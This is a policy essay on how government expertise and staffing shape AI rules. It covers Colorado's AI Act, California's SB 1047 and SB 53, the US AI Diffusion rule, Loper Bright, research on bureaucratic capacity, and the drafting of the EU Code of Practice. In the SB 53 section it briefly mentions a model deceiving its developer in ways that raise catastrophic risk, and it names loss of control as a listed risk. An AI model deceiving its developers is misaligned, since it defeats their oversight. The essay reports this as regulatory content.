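Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI systems that help make "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan, and was meant to prevent discrimination. It was not a frontier AI law, but it is useful here because its full history, from introduction to repeal, is on the public record.

The bill went through the legislature in four weeks. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records its introduction on 10 April and its final passage on 8 May, the last day of the session. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it nine days later with a letter asking legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect.

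Industry complained about the speed and the wording. The Colorado Sun (2024) quotes a letter from the Colorado Technology Association, which said the definition of AI was broad enough to describe all software and nobody seemed to understand how the vague requirements would work in practice. The association had an obvious interest in a weaker law. But the text was also partly borrowed. Its main sponsor said a Connecticut bill had influenced it, and Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, traced its origins to model legislation by Workday, an HR technology company. Workday said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado.

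Colorado systematically reviewed the law's definitions after passing it. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists a law professor's presentation on legal and technical definitions of AI in September 2024, four months after the signing. The task force sorted the disputed provisions by how hard they would be to fix, which helps to separate technical faults from political ones. Members thought that, given more time, they could agree on a more specific definition of "consequential decision" and on better exemptions. They could not agree on the meaning of "substantial factor", which determined how much a system had to influence a decision before the law applied, or on whether developers should have a duty of care.

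More expertise could have improved the provisions that members thought they could fix. It would not have settled the others, because industry and consumer groups wanted different laws. Labels can also make such a disagreement look like mainly a problem of wording. *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), a presentation for three business groups, lists "substantial factor" among the definitions to "tailor and clarify".

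An attempt to amend the law in 2025 failed, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The legislature instead delayed the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, and the attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing the law. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 Act never took effect and no court had to decide what "substantial factor" meant.

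According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law excludes spell-checkers, calculators, antivirus software and ordinary spreadsheets, which answers the complaint that the old one could cover all software. To be covered, a system must now "materially influence" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The attorney general may define the phrase further. These changes improve the drafting. The legislature also removed the duty of care and the requirement for impact assessments, a policy change that industry had wanted.

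The replacement law also has a deadline problem, because it gives the attorney general until 1 January 2027, the day it takes effect, to adopt rules on what companies must tell people after an adverse decision. If the attorney general adopts the rules just before the deadline, companies will have no time to prepare the notices.

### California: expert advice and what the legislature did with it

SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and to modified versions on which someone had spent at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to submit safety plans, face liability for some harms and be able to shut their models down. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon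 Valley* (2024) reports that the shutdown duty covered only models that the developer directly controlled. That limit shows some technical understanding, because a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill's size and cost threshold could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of where AI capabilities were heading. His stated reasons for the veto were, in effect, that the drafters had chosen a bad proxy for danger without enough evidence.

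Later events make that explanation less convincing. Newsom convened a working group of academics, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. The group produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report suggested that compute thresholds might be the "most attractive option" and warned against thresholds based on the developer, such as its number of employees, because these could miss important companies. Newsom then signed SB 53 in September 2025, with the same 10^26 threshold. The working group may have changed his mind about compute, but SB 53 also dropped most of what the industry had disliked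 in SB 1047, and that probably mattered more.

An analysis of *SB 53* by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes that the bill's supporters made "to address opposition concerns", which is unusually direct evidence of cause. Several of them affect how well the law will work:

- The full duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million in the earlier version. Revenue is a property of the developer, the kind of threshold that the working group had warned against. A well-funded start-up with nothing yet to sell could train a model beyond 10^26 without having to publish and follow a safety framework, although it would still have to publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents.
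- The attorney general lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's technology department will recommend changes each year, but the legislature has to pass them.
- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- Some categories of "critical safety incident" now require actual harm. If someone steals a frontier model's weights, the developer has to report it under that heading only if the theft results in death or injury.

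The EU guidelines treat the theft of model weights as a serious incident in itself. A thief can copy the weights in hours and misuse them months later, and nobody may be able to trace the harm back to the theft. If a theft has to be reported only after an injury, the report may come too late or not at all. California's legislature narrowed its definition of an incident even though expert advice was available.

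Compliance with SB 53 is also hard to test against any outside standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill sets no standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, so the state can compare its conduct with its promises, but a developer that promises less can comply more easily.

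Someone with technical knowledge clearly worked on other parts of the text. Deception by a model counts as a critical safety incident if it deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, except during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Without the exception, developers would have to file a report whenever their own tests elicited such deception, which would discourage testing.

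### The AI Diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes the rule as combining the first US export control on model weights with a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS staff not to enforce it.

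In 2024 BIS had a budget of about $190 million and fewer than 600 staff, who dealt with tens of thousands of licence applications a year for everything from machine tools to chemicals. It does not publish how many of its staff understand frontier models. A global licensing system for chips would have added a great deal of work, and BIS may have been too small to manage it.

That doubt concerns how BIS would have administered the rule, and there is little sign that understaffing led to errors in the text. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* calls the controls "expansive and complex", but complex rules can be technically sound. BIS limited the control on weights to certain closed models, which makes sense because export licensing can't contain weights that are already public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce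 Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) did not identify any technically wrong threshold or definition. It attributed the withdrawal to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in a second tier.

The timing suggests that one administration rushed the rule at the end of its term, and the next made a political decision to withdraw it. Of the American examples, this one least supports the idea that a lack of expertise ruins rules. It shows that a rule needs political support to last, and that careful technical drafting alone doesn't secure it.

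### Loper Bright and the price of vague statutes

For forty years, under a doctrine named after the 1984 Supreme Court case *Chevron*, US courts accepted a federal agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. Congress could therefore leave a technical term undefined and expect the agency's specialists to define it.

The Supreme Court overturned that doctrine in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, especially if it is well reasoned and consistent over time, but they don't have to defer to it.

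Suppose Congress required "advanced AI models" to undergo testing but left the phrase undefined. An agency might set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and later lower it as training became more efficient. Before 2024, a court would probably have accepted both numbers as reasonable. Now a company can argue that the best reading of "advanced" excludes its model, and a judge with no technical staff has to decide. The ruling may fix the meaning of the phrase, leaving the agency less room to change its threshold later. At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan cited AI as a field where Congress would want people who understood the subject to fill gaps in the law.

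Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency explicit power to define a term or fill in details, and courts then check that the agency has stayed within that power and reasoned sensibly. Courts also still give weight to an agency's factual findings. A drafter could therefore write that "advanced AI model" means a model above a compute threshold that the Commerce Department sets by regulation, after considering listed evidence about capabilities. But the drafter has to know in advance which terms will need updating and which evidence bears on them. *Loper Bright* thus shifts some of the need for expertise from the agency, which can work on a problem for years, to Congress and its small drafting offices.

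The effect of *Loper Bright* is limited. It applies to federal statutes, so California's and Colorado's courts follow their own rules when they interpret state law. Federal law also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review, so the ruling would have mattered little to the Diffusion rule. The EU never had an equivalent of *Chevron* deference for the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines bind no one but the Commission, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

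### When broad wording is the right choice

Vague wording can come from expertise as well as from a lack of it, because people who understand a fast-moving technology well may be the least willing to put its current details into a statute. Technology's Legal Edge describes one EU standard as "left deliberately broad" because its drafters expected it to evolve. The AI Act takes a similar approach when it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission reads this as a level that will move over time, whereas a list of dangerous abilities written in 2024 would already look dated.

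Broad duties are also harder to evade. A company can stay under a threshold of 10^25 operations by training a model with 9.9 × 10^24, but avoiding a duty to take reasonable care is much harder. Courts have applied that standard to new machines for well over a century without legislators having to describe each one.

A law can set a general duty and leave the details for later if it names a body to interpret the duty, that body has the technical staff to do it, and companies learn what it expects before they face penalties. The EU's systemic-risk rules come closest to this, with a broad statutory test and an initial compute threshold that the Commission can revise. Colorado enacted a broad duty in 2024 before working out the details, and the groups that needed to agree on them never did. California's SB 53 sets a clear compute threshold, but if training methods change again and make 10^26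 the wrong number, the technology department can only write a report and wait for the legislature to act.

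## Does more capacity produce better rules?

The histories of Colorado's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the EU guidelines can't show whether better-staffed governments write better rules. Several causes shaped each text, and there is no way to observe what Colorado would have written if more engineers had worked on its bill during the four weeks it took to pass. Researchers who study government more generally have far more cases to compare, including about 75,000 Italian laws and 16 million public purchases in Russia.

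The idea that more government capacity produces better rules is popular in Washington. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Competent Bureaucracy* (2026) argues that without competent agencies, legislatures become "little more than debating societies". That argument is about carrying laws out, and the evidence for it is fairly good. There is much less evidence that capacity improves the wording of laws, and none of it comes from AI rules.

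### How would anyone measure a good rule?

A well-drafted rule covers what its authors intended, gives companies a duty they can meet and officials can check, and survives technical change and lawsuits. Governments don't record any of this directly, so researchers have to use proxies.

| Measure | What a bad score may reveal | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections and amendments | A fault serious enough for someone to fix | Planned updates look like failures, and faults that suit a powerful group stay in place |
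| Defeats in court | A procedural error, or an agency exceeding its powers | Companies mostly sue over strict rules, so a rule that is too weak seldom reaches a judge |
| Missed deadlines | Too few staff for the work | The legislature may have set an impossible date, and a careless text can arrive on time |
| Length of review | A backlog, or a dispute about the draft | Careful checking also takes time |
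| Cost of compliance | Duties that burden companies for little benefit | A rule that requires nothing costs nothing, and companies supply many of the estimates |
| Style of the text | Sentences that readers will struggle to follow | A wrong number in a clear sentence |

The same law can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Colorado's 2024 Act never lost in court, because no court ruled on it, but the legislature delayed and then replaced it. SB 53 probably does well on cost of compliance, partly because its drafters removed audits and narrowed what developers must report.

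A closer measure would compare the models a rule covers with the models it ought to cover. Suppose a panel of experts lists 20 models that need supervision, and a compute threshold catches 25, of which 15 are on the list. The rule misses five models and unnecessarily burdens the makers of ten others. The European Commission did something similar when it reconsidered its reference models and raised its lower threshold. Repeating the exercise each year would show whether a threshold was going out of date. But the panel would have to agree on its list before seeing the results, and experts who disagree about which models are dangerous would score the same rule differently.

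### Why a weak agency can stay weak

The best-known theory of low capacity comes from the political scientists Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*. They modelled a legislature that passes a law and an agency that carries it out. The agency's officials have their own policy views and can't always produce the result they aim for. In the model, a low-capacity agency is one whose results land far from its aim.

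A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the argument works:

1. Policy is a point on a line. Legislators want it at 0, and the agency's officials want it at 10.
2. The law sets a cap of 4. If the result lands above the cap, the officials suffer a penalty worth 80.
3. The officials choose where to aim. Aiming away from 10 costs them the square of the distance, so an aim of 3 costs 49.
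4. The result lands at random within some margin on either side of the aim.

If the margin is 1, the officials can aim at 3 and be certain of obeying the law. Their loss is then 49, which is less than the penalty, so they comply.

If the margin is 8, they would have to aim at −4 to be certain, at a cost of 196. They would rather take some risk. For an aim of *a*, their chance of breaking the law is (*a* + 4)/16, so they look for the aim that minimises:

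(10 − *a*)² + 80 × (*a* + 4)/16

The officials in the imprecise agency aim for 7.5 and break the law 72 percent of the time, although they have the same preferences as those in the precise agency and face the same law and penalty. They gain too little from restraint, because moving their aim from 5 to 3 would reduce the risk of a breach by only 12.5 percentage points. The same move takes the precise agency from certain breach to certain compliance.

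Stricter wording doesn't help much either. If legislators lower the cap from 4 to 3, the precise agency moves its aim from 3 to 2, but the imprecise agency stays at 7.5. With a cap of 0, officials in both agencies would do better to ignore the law and accept the penalty.

Legislators also have less reason to delegate to an imprecise agency. If they judge results by the average squared distance from their target of 0, where lower is better, the precise agency scores 9.3 and the imprecise one 77.6. Suppose legislators who wrote every detail into the statute themselves would typically miss the target by 5, because they know less than the officials, for a score of 25. They should then delegate the details if the agency is precise and write them themselves if it is imprecise. For AI, an imprecise agency would mean putting the technical numbers in the statute.

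An agency can stay weak because early improvements, such as a first round of hiring, change its behaviour least. In this example, the imprecise agency's aim is 10 − *F*/(4*e*), where *F* is the penalty and *e* is the margin of error. Reducing the margin from 8 to 7 moves the aim by about 0.4, while reducing it from 4 to 3 moves it by about 1.7. Tougher courts also achieve little on their own, since raising the penalty by half, to 120, only moves the aim from 7.5 to 6.25. Huber and McCarty concluded that politicians in low-capacity states have little incentive to reform either the bureaucracy or the courts.

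An AI regulator that tests models imprecisely will sometimes clear a dangerous model and penalise a safe one, and companies will learn that careful compliance gives them little protection. But Huber and McCarty were writing about states where capacity is low throughout government. Britain could draw on a capable civil service when it set up UK AISI, which grew quickly. The trap Huber and McCarty describe gives politicians a reason to put off reform, but politicians can still choose to fund it. Their model also fits the US testing centre at NIST poorly, because the centre has no rules to enforce.

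### Staff shortages and slow reviews

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small part of the White House budget office, reviews major federal regulations before agencies issue them. It can send a draft back or hold it up for months, though it can't formally veto one.

*Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) uses data on more than 22,000 regulations that OIRA had reviewed. Politics affected how long the reviews took, but they also took longer when the office had too few people and too much work. A shortage of staff also limited the president's ability to speed up the rules he cared about most.

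That last result probably carries over to AI, because having too much work for too few people is a general problem. If Congress told the Commerce Department to write binding rules for frontier models, OIRA would normally review them, and the review might be slow even with presidential support. A delay of a few months would matter more for AI than for most subjects, since a new generation of models could arrive in the meantime. But Bolton and colleagues measured how much capacity the reviewers had and how fast they worked, so their results don't show whether a better-staffed agency sends OIRA a better draft, or whether a longer review improves it.

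National averages are also a poor guide to any one agency. Bednar (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, developed new measures of policymaking capacity in US federal agencies and found that capacity varies more widely than people often assume. So even if the US government is generally good at making rules, that is little help in predicting how the Commerce Department would handle a rule on AI.

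### Italy's laws after 1987

*From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) is the largest of these studies to look at the wording of laws. It analyzes the text of 75,865 Italian laws from 1948 to 2016, about 100 million words in total. For most of that period, Italian politics was stable and the Christian Democrats were in every government. The party system collapsed after the Cold War, and shorter parliaments and shifting coalitions followed.

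Parliament's legislative output then rose from 261,000 words a quarter to 475,000, and the average law grew from under 4 pages to almost 13. The quality of the writing fell on all four of the study's indicators, which came from manuals on legal drafting.

| Indicator | Before 1987 | From 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length, in characters | 198 | 241 |
| Gerunds per 1,000 words | 0.46 | 1.91 |
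| Share of laws with a preamble | 37% | 68% |
| References to other laws per 1,000 words | 6.2 | 11.7 |

Gerunds are a useful indicator of unclear legal drafting because in Italian they tend to obscure the subject of a sentence, which in a law is often the person who must act.

Germany is a useful comparison because it also went through the end of the Cold War and had to absorb the same European single-market laws. References to other laws stayed at about 2.7 per 1,000 words there, and the researchers found no statistically clear jump in the volume of legislation. That makes Italy's political instability a more likely cause than events that affected both countries.

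Gratton and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of politicians' reputations. When officials carry out reforms slowly, voters don't find out before the next election whether a reform was good. A less able politician can then look like a reformer by passing a bad law. Each new law adds to the officials' workload and slows them further, which makes the next bad law safer to pass. As in Huber and McCarty's model, a country can get stuck in this cycle. Gratton and colleagues add that slow bureaucracies may drive away able officials, who find it harder to win promotion on results.

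The researchers also compared individual members of parliament, counting them as less competent if they earned less than the median after adjustment for factors such as age and region. The laws these members sponsored scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower on a combined index of drafting quality. When the researchers tested the four indicators separately, only the use of gerunds differed significantly at the usual 5 percent level. Earnings are also a doubtful guide to legislative skill, since a well-paid surgeon may be bad at writing laws.

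The effect of short parliaments is clearer. In parliaments that ran their full five years, less competent members introduced about 1.8 fewer bills each than their colleagues. In parliaments that ended early, the gap was about 0.5, too small to distinguish from zero. Members of these shorter parliaments had good reason to expect an early end, because their governments had small majorities or none in the Senate.

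For AI rules, the study supports the suspicion that haste damages legal text, as it seems to have done in Colorado. It is much weaker evidence about staffing, because it measures the competence of politicians and gauges bureaucratic inefficiency mainly by how often the word "bureaucracy" appeared on the front page of *Corriere della Sera*. A 2016 survey cited in the study also suggests that staffing was a secondary problem. Of 1,688 Italian officials, 67 percent named excessive legislation as a cause of poor performance, while fewer than a third named a lack of resources.

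The style indicators would also measure little of an AI law's technical content. The EU AI Act has 180 recitals and refers constantly to other EU laws, so it would score badly on two of the four indicators whatever its merits. Mistyping its threshold as 10^15 instead of 10^25 would not have changed any of the four scores.

### What competent officials are worth in procurement

Government purchases are easier to study than laws because they have prices, delivery dates and budgets. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) uses data on 16 million purchases in Russia between 2011 and 2016. It concentrates on off-the-shelf goods, where an official's job is simply to get a low price, and sorts the contracts by their wording to compare similar purchases.

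Many officials worked with several organisations, so the researchers could separate an official's effect from that of the school, hospital or ministry making the purchase. They observed organisations change their purchasing official 65,000 times. Prices fell by an average of 18 percent when an organisation moved from an official in the worst quarter to one in the best, and rose by a similar amount when the change went the other way.

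Best and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the variation in prices to officials and organisations, split about evenly between the two. That figure appears to be a ratio of standard deviations (about 0.49 to 1.28). The share of variance, which is the more common measure, would be about 15 percent. The potential savings are still large. Raising the weakest quarter of officials to the 75th percentile would save 4.6 percent of spending, and doing the same for weak organisations as well would bring the total to roughly 12 to 14 percent, or about $10 billion a year. Improving officials alone would therefore achieve only about a third of the possible savings.

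One of their cases comes close to a drafting problem. An official buying winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov excluded a supplier because its application didn't give the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids followed, and the orphanage paid almost the maximum price. A badly chosen test in an AI rule could keep out a small developer just as this pointless requirement kept out a supplier.

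Buying boots is still very different from regulating AI. A purchasing official, unlike someone writing AI rules, knows what a good result looks like and sees the price within weeks. Frontier AI rules also pass through many hands, which may limit how much one good or bad official matters. But a wrong threshold binds every company the law covers, while an overpriced contract costs one organisation money.

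American contracts for services and construction work are a better comparison because they require technical knowledge, legal knowledge and negotiating skill, which usually come from different people. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) studied 96 federal bureaus between 2010 and 2015. It measured competence by surveying employees about the overall quality of their unit's work, and compared their ratings with delays, cost overruns and renegotiations.

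Comparing agencies by their results alone would misleadingly suggest that competence does harm. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest competence ratings, but their contracts ran later and further over budget than those of the two lowest-rated agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Justice. This is probably because NASA buys things that are harder to deliver.

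To get around this, the researchers used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and professionals, which disrupt a bureau but are unrelated to how difficult its contracts are. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in competence cut delays by 23 percent and cost overruns by 29 percent, and roughly halved the number of renegotiations. These effects were about ten times as large as those in the simple comparison.

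The method assumes that a death affects contracts only by making the bureau less competent. A death could also delay a contract directly, for instance because nobody else knows where the negotiations stand, and the study would then overstate the value of competence. The survey question is also very broad. But a VoxEU column on the research reports that performance persists within individual bureaus and varies little between whole departments, which fits Bednar's point about averages.

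Decarolis and colleagues also found evidence that a bureau's competence depends more on cooperation among staff than on individual skills. They call the evidence suggestive because their method can't separate the two cleanly. Cooperation matters for AI rules because engineers and lawyers need to correct each other's drafts. An agency that hires 30 engineers and seats them away from its lawyers may benefit little from them. The deaths of managers and other highly paid professionals were also the most damaging, which suggests that the EU AI safety unit's long period without a permanent head was worse than a shortage of a few evaluators.

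The number of staff matters as well as their quality. *Buyers' Workload and R&D Procurement Outcomes* (Giuffrida and Raiteri, 2022) examines research contracts from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, using unexpected changes in the timing of retirements to isolate the effect of workload. One more contracting officer, with the budget and number of purchases unchanged, raised the chance that a contract would produce a patent by 2.5 percentage points. The laboratory's contracting is probably the closest match to the work of an AI institute that pays outside researchers to develop tests. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful research and would be a poor one for safety evaluations, but the result suggests that part of a bigger grants budget would be wasted without more people to manage it.

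### Could more staff make rules worse?

The most competent agencies seem to get the hardest work in procurement, but they could get the easier work in rule-writing. A minister might give a strong agency a well-defined job that is likely to succeed, and leave a weaker one with a vague mandate that nobody else wanted. The strong agency would then produce clearer rules partly because it had clearer instructions.

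Political attention could also produce both well-staffed agencies and better rules. A government that cares about AI will fund the agency, allow time for consultation and resolve disputes between ministries. A study comparing countries would then find better rules where agencies are well staffed, even if the rules were better mainly because of the time and attention they received.

More staff can also write more. Another ten lawyers may find ten more exceptions that are each sensible but together make the rule harder for a small company to follow. Volume is a worry because the Italian index of drafting quality fell by about 5 percent after a quarter in which parliament passed about 35 percent more text than expected. Gratton and colleagues didn't count drafters, so they can't say whether larger drafting teams produce longer laws. Some detail is worth the added length, such as the Commission's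 rules on which synthetic data counts towards training compute.

Statistical analysis is unlikely to show soon whether more capacity produces better AI rules, because there are three main institutions and only a handful of legal texts. The Commission's planned recruitment in 2027 will at least allow a comparison of its work before and after, but the models will have changed too.

Governments that can't expand their staff quickly can instead write rules that suit the staff they have. The Russian study offers some support for this. Russia introduced a preference for domestic goods, under which a winning bidder with foreign goods received only 85 percent of its bid. The preference cut prices by 12 percent when the least effective quarter of buyers applied it, because their auctions had attracted few bidders and the change drew in local firms. When the most effective quarter applied it, prices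 fell by only 0.7 percent.

By analogy, a poorly staffed AI regulator may do better with a simple compute threshold and a fixed list of required documents, even though the threshold will sometimes cover the wrong models. Enforcing a broad duty to manage severe risks requires officials who can tell a serious risk assessment from a superficial one. If legislators expect the regulator to grow, they can start with the simple rule and give the regulator power to replace the threshold later.

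## What happens when outsiders write the technical part?

A government short of specialists can have others write the technical parts of its rules. The EU asked independent academics to draft its Code of Practice and standards bodies to draft its technical standards. California requires large AI companies to write their own safety rules, and the US Department of Transportation plans to have an AI model write first drafts of regulations. Officials still have to decide what the text must achieve and be able to tell whether it does.

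### Who wrote the EU Code of Practice?

The idea of a code of practice for general-purpose models emerged from the last negotiations over the AI Act in late 2023, after France, Germany and Italy had called for "mandatory self-regulation" in place of untested legal requirements. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council had originally proposed one. General-purpose AI had also entered the bill late, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that this left the provisions on it underspecified. The Code therefore had to supply much of the detail.

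The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, nine months after it entered into force. The AI Office at first leaned towards a closed process but opened it after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting, on 30 September 2024.

The AI Office appointed 13 unpaid independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. Of the other three, one covered how to identify and assess severe risks, one how to reduce them by technical means, and one how a company should manage them internally. Most of the chairs had backgrounds in computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. More than half worked at institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford and Oxford. The Office gave the chairs legal advice.

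The chairs produced a 36-page draft in November 2024, a 66-page draft in December and a third draft in March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July, ten weeks late. The Office had intended to appoint one person to keep the groups' work consistent but never did, and the drafts diverged in style and structure. The Commission published three separately written chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and has let companies choose which to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

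Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). A later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories and doesn't include Meta or the big Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

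### What changed under pressure?

Industry strongly opposed the second draft. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and described the working group leaders as members of civil society.

Civil society groups thought industry had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on insider interviews and confidential lobby papers, lists several ways the third draft was weaker than the second.

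| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | One of the "other types of risk for potential consideration" |
| Datasets from third parties | Carry out copyright due diligence | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
| Uses of the model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

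Google and Microsoft had asked for the first of these changes in identical wording, in papers they sent to member states. The shared wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but weaker evidence of why the chairs agreed to the change. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports 336 written submissions on the second draft, so many others commented too. The companies also argued that the draft went beyond the AI Act, and a chair might have accepted that legal argument on its merits. The chairs can't easily settle the question because they signed confidentiality declarations that last until July 2030.

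The evidence on access is stronger. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the Office invited model developers, about half of them American, to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Some 350 other organisations were limited to crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on them. The Office normally considered the top ten. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* adds that members could also ask to speak, but only ten preselected people could speak at each meeting.

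Google complained of the opposite, that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. It was right by number of organisations, since developers made up fewer than one in ten. Under the AI Act, though, the Office may invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while other groups may only support the process. Developers also know things that the chairs needed to find out, such as how long a test takes and what it costs. But a chair who hears about a safeguard's cost in a workshop and its benefits in a questionnaire may give the cost more weight.

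Companies had further leverage because the code was voluntary, and it would have embarrassed the Commission if no big developer had signed. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that some in the EU had come to treat signatures as the measure of success, which let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. They also wrote that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission.

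Governments and legislators applied pressure too. The US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter pushing back against the Code (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025). From the other side, members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the critics included people who had helped shape the AI Act.

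The final Code did not restore discrimination to the list of risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model must assess. That list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which ones apply. Even so, leading members of the Parliament called the result a compromise that kept the core protections.

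Concessions also achieved less than they might have. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, a month before the weaker third draft appeared, and the changes did not win it over. The Commission had its own leverage, since it could write common rules itself if the Code failed. Christoph notes that companies that stay outside the Code can also expect more requests for information.

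### What did the AI Office keep for itself?

The AI Office wrote the consultation questions, chose the chairs and ran the drafting rounds. It also kept some of the legally important work for itself. The Act lists the summary of training data among the subjects for a code, but the Office prepared the template for that summary itself. All providers have to use the template, whether or not they signed the Code. In the second draft of the Code, the Office inserted a note suggesting that the text on the meaning of "systemic risk" might belong in the Office's own guidelines.

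The EU's AI Office hired contractors even to run the process of drafting its AI code. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to model developers. Wavestone, the lead contractor, won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was already supporting the Office. Intellera's owner, Accenture, works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The biggest US technology companies were paying members of the third contractor, the think tank CEPS. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman.

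The contractors mostly organised meetings and collected questions, but insiders said they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A summary can leave out an objection without anyone noticing. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. There is no public evidence that the contractors distorted anything.

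The Office's last job was to judge the finished text. On 1 August 2025, the Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessment that the Code was adequate. This was three weeks after the final version appeared and one day before the duties began to apply.

The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes a complaint from a member of the European Parliament that the Code seems to exempt developers, in some circumstances, from the Act's requirement to keep information on their models' energy consumption up to date. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. If that is correct, officials who found one bad clause in July 2025 had to accept it or reject the entire Code just before the duties began, so they needed to catch mistakes during the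 drafting.

### Why did the harmonised standards run late?

Unlike the Code, a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance. The EU's first AI standards concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and cover subjects including risk management, data quality and human oversight. In 2023, before the AI Act had passed, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. It amended the request in 2025. Neither version covered general-purpose models, so frontier developers still rely on the Code.

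CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the two bodies acknowledged the work was behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026. Adam Leon Smith, a participant in AI standards work, blames the delay on the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and a timetable that was tight from the start. Some of the Act's requirements had no existing international standard to build on. JTC 21 is also unusually large and diverse, and its members have to reach consensus.

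A standard for software that ranks job applicants has to define what counts as an accurate ranking before it can specify how accurate the software must be, whereas a standard for a ladder can simply specify the weight it must hold. The committee writing the software standard has to invent a test and then persuade the companies that will pay for it to agree.

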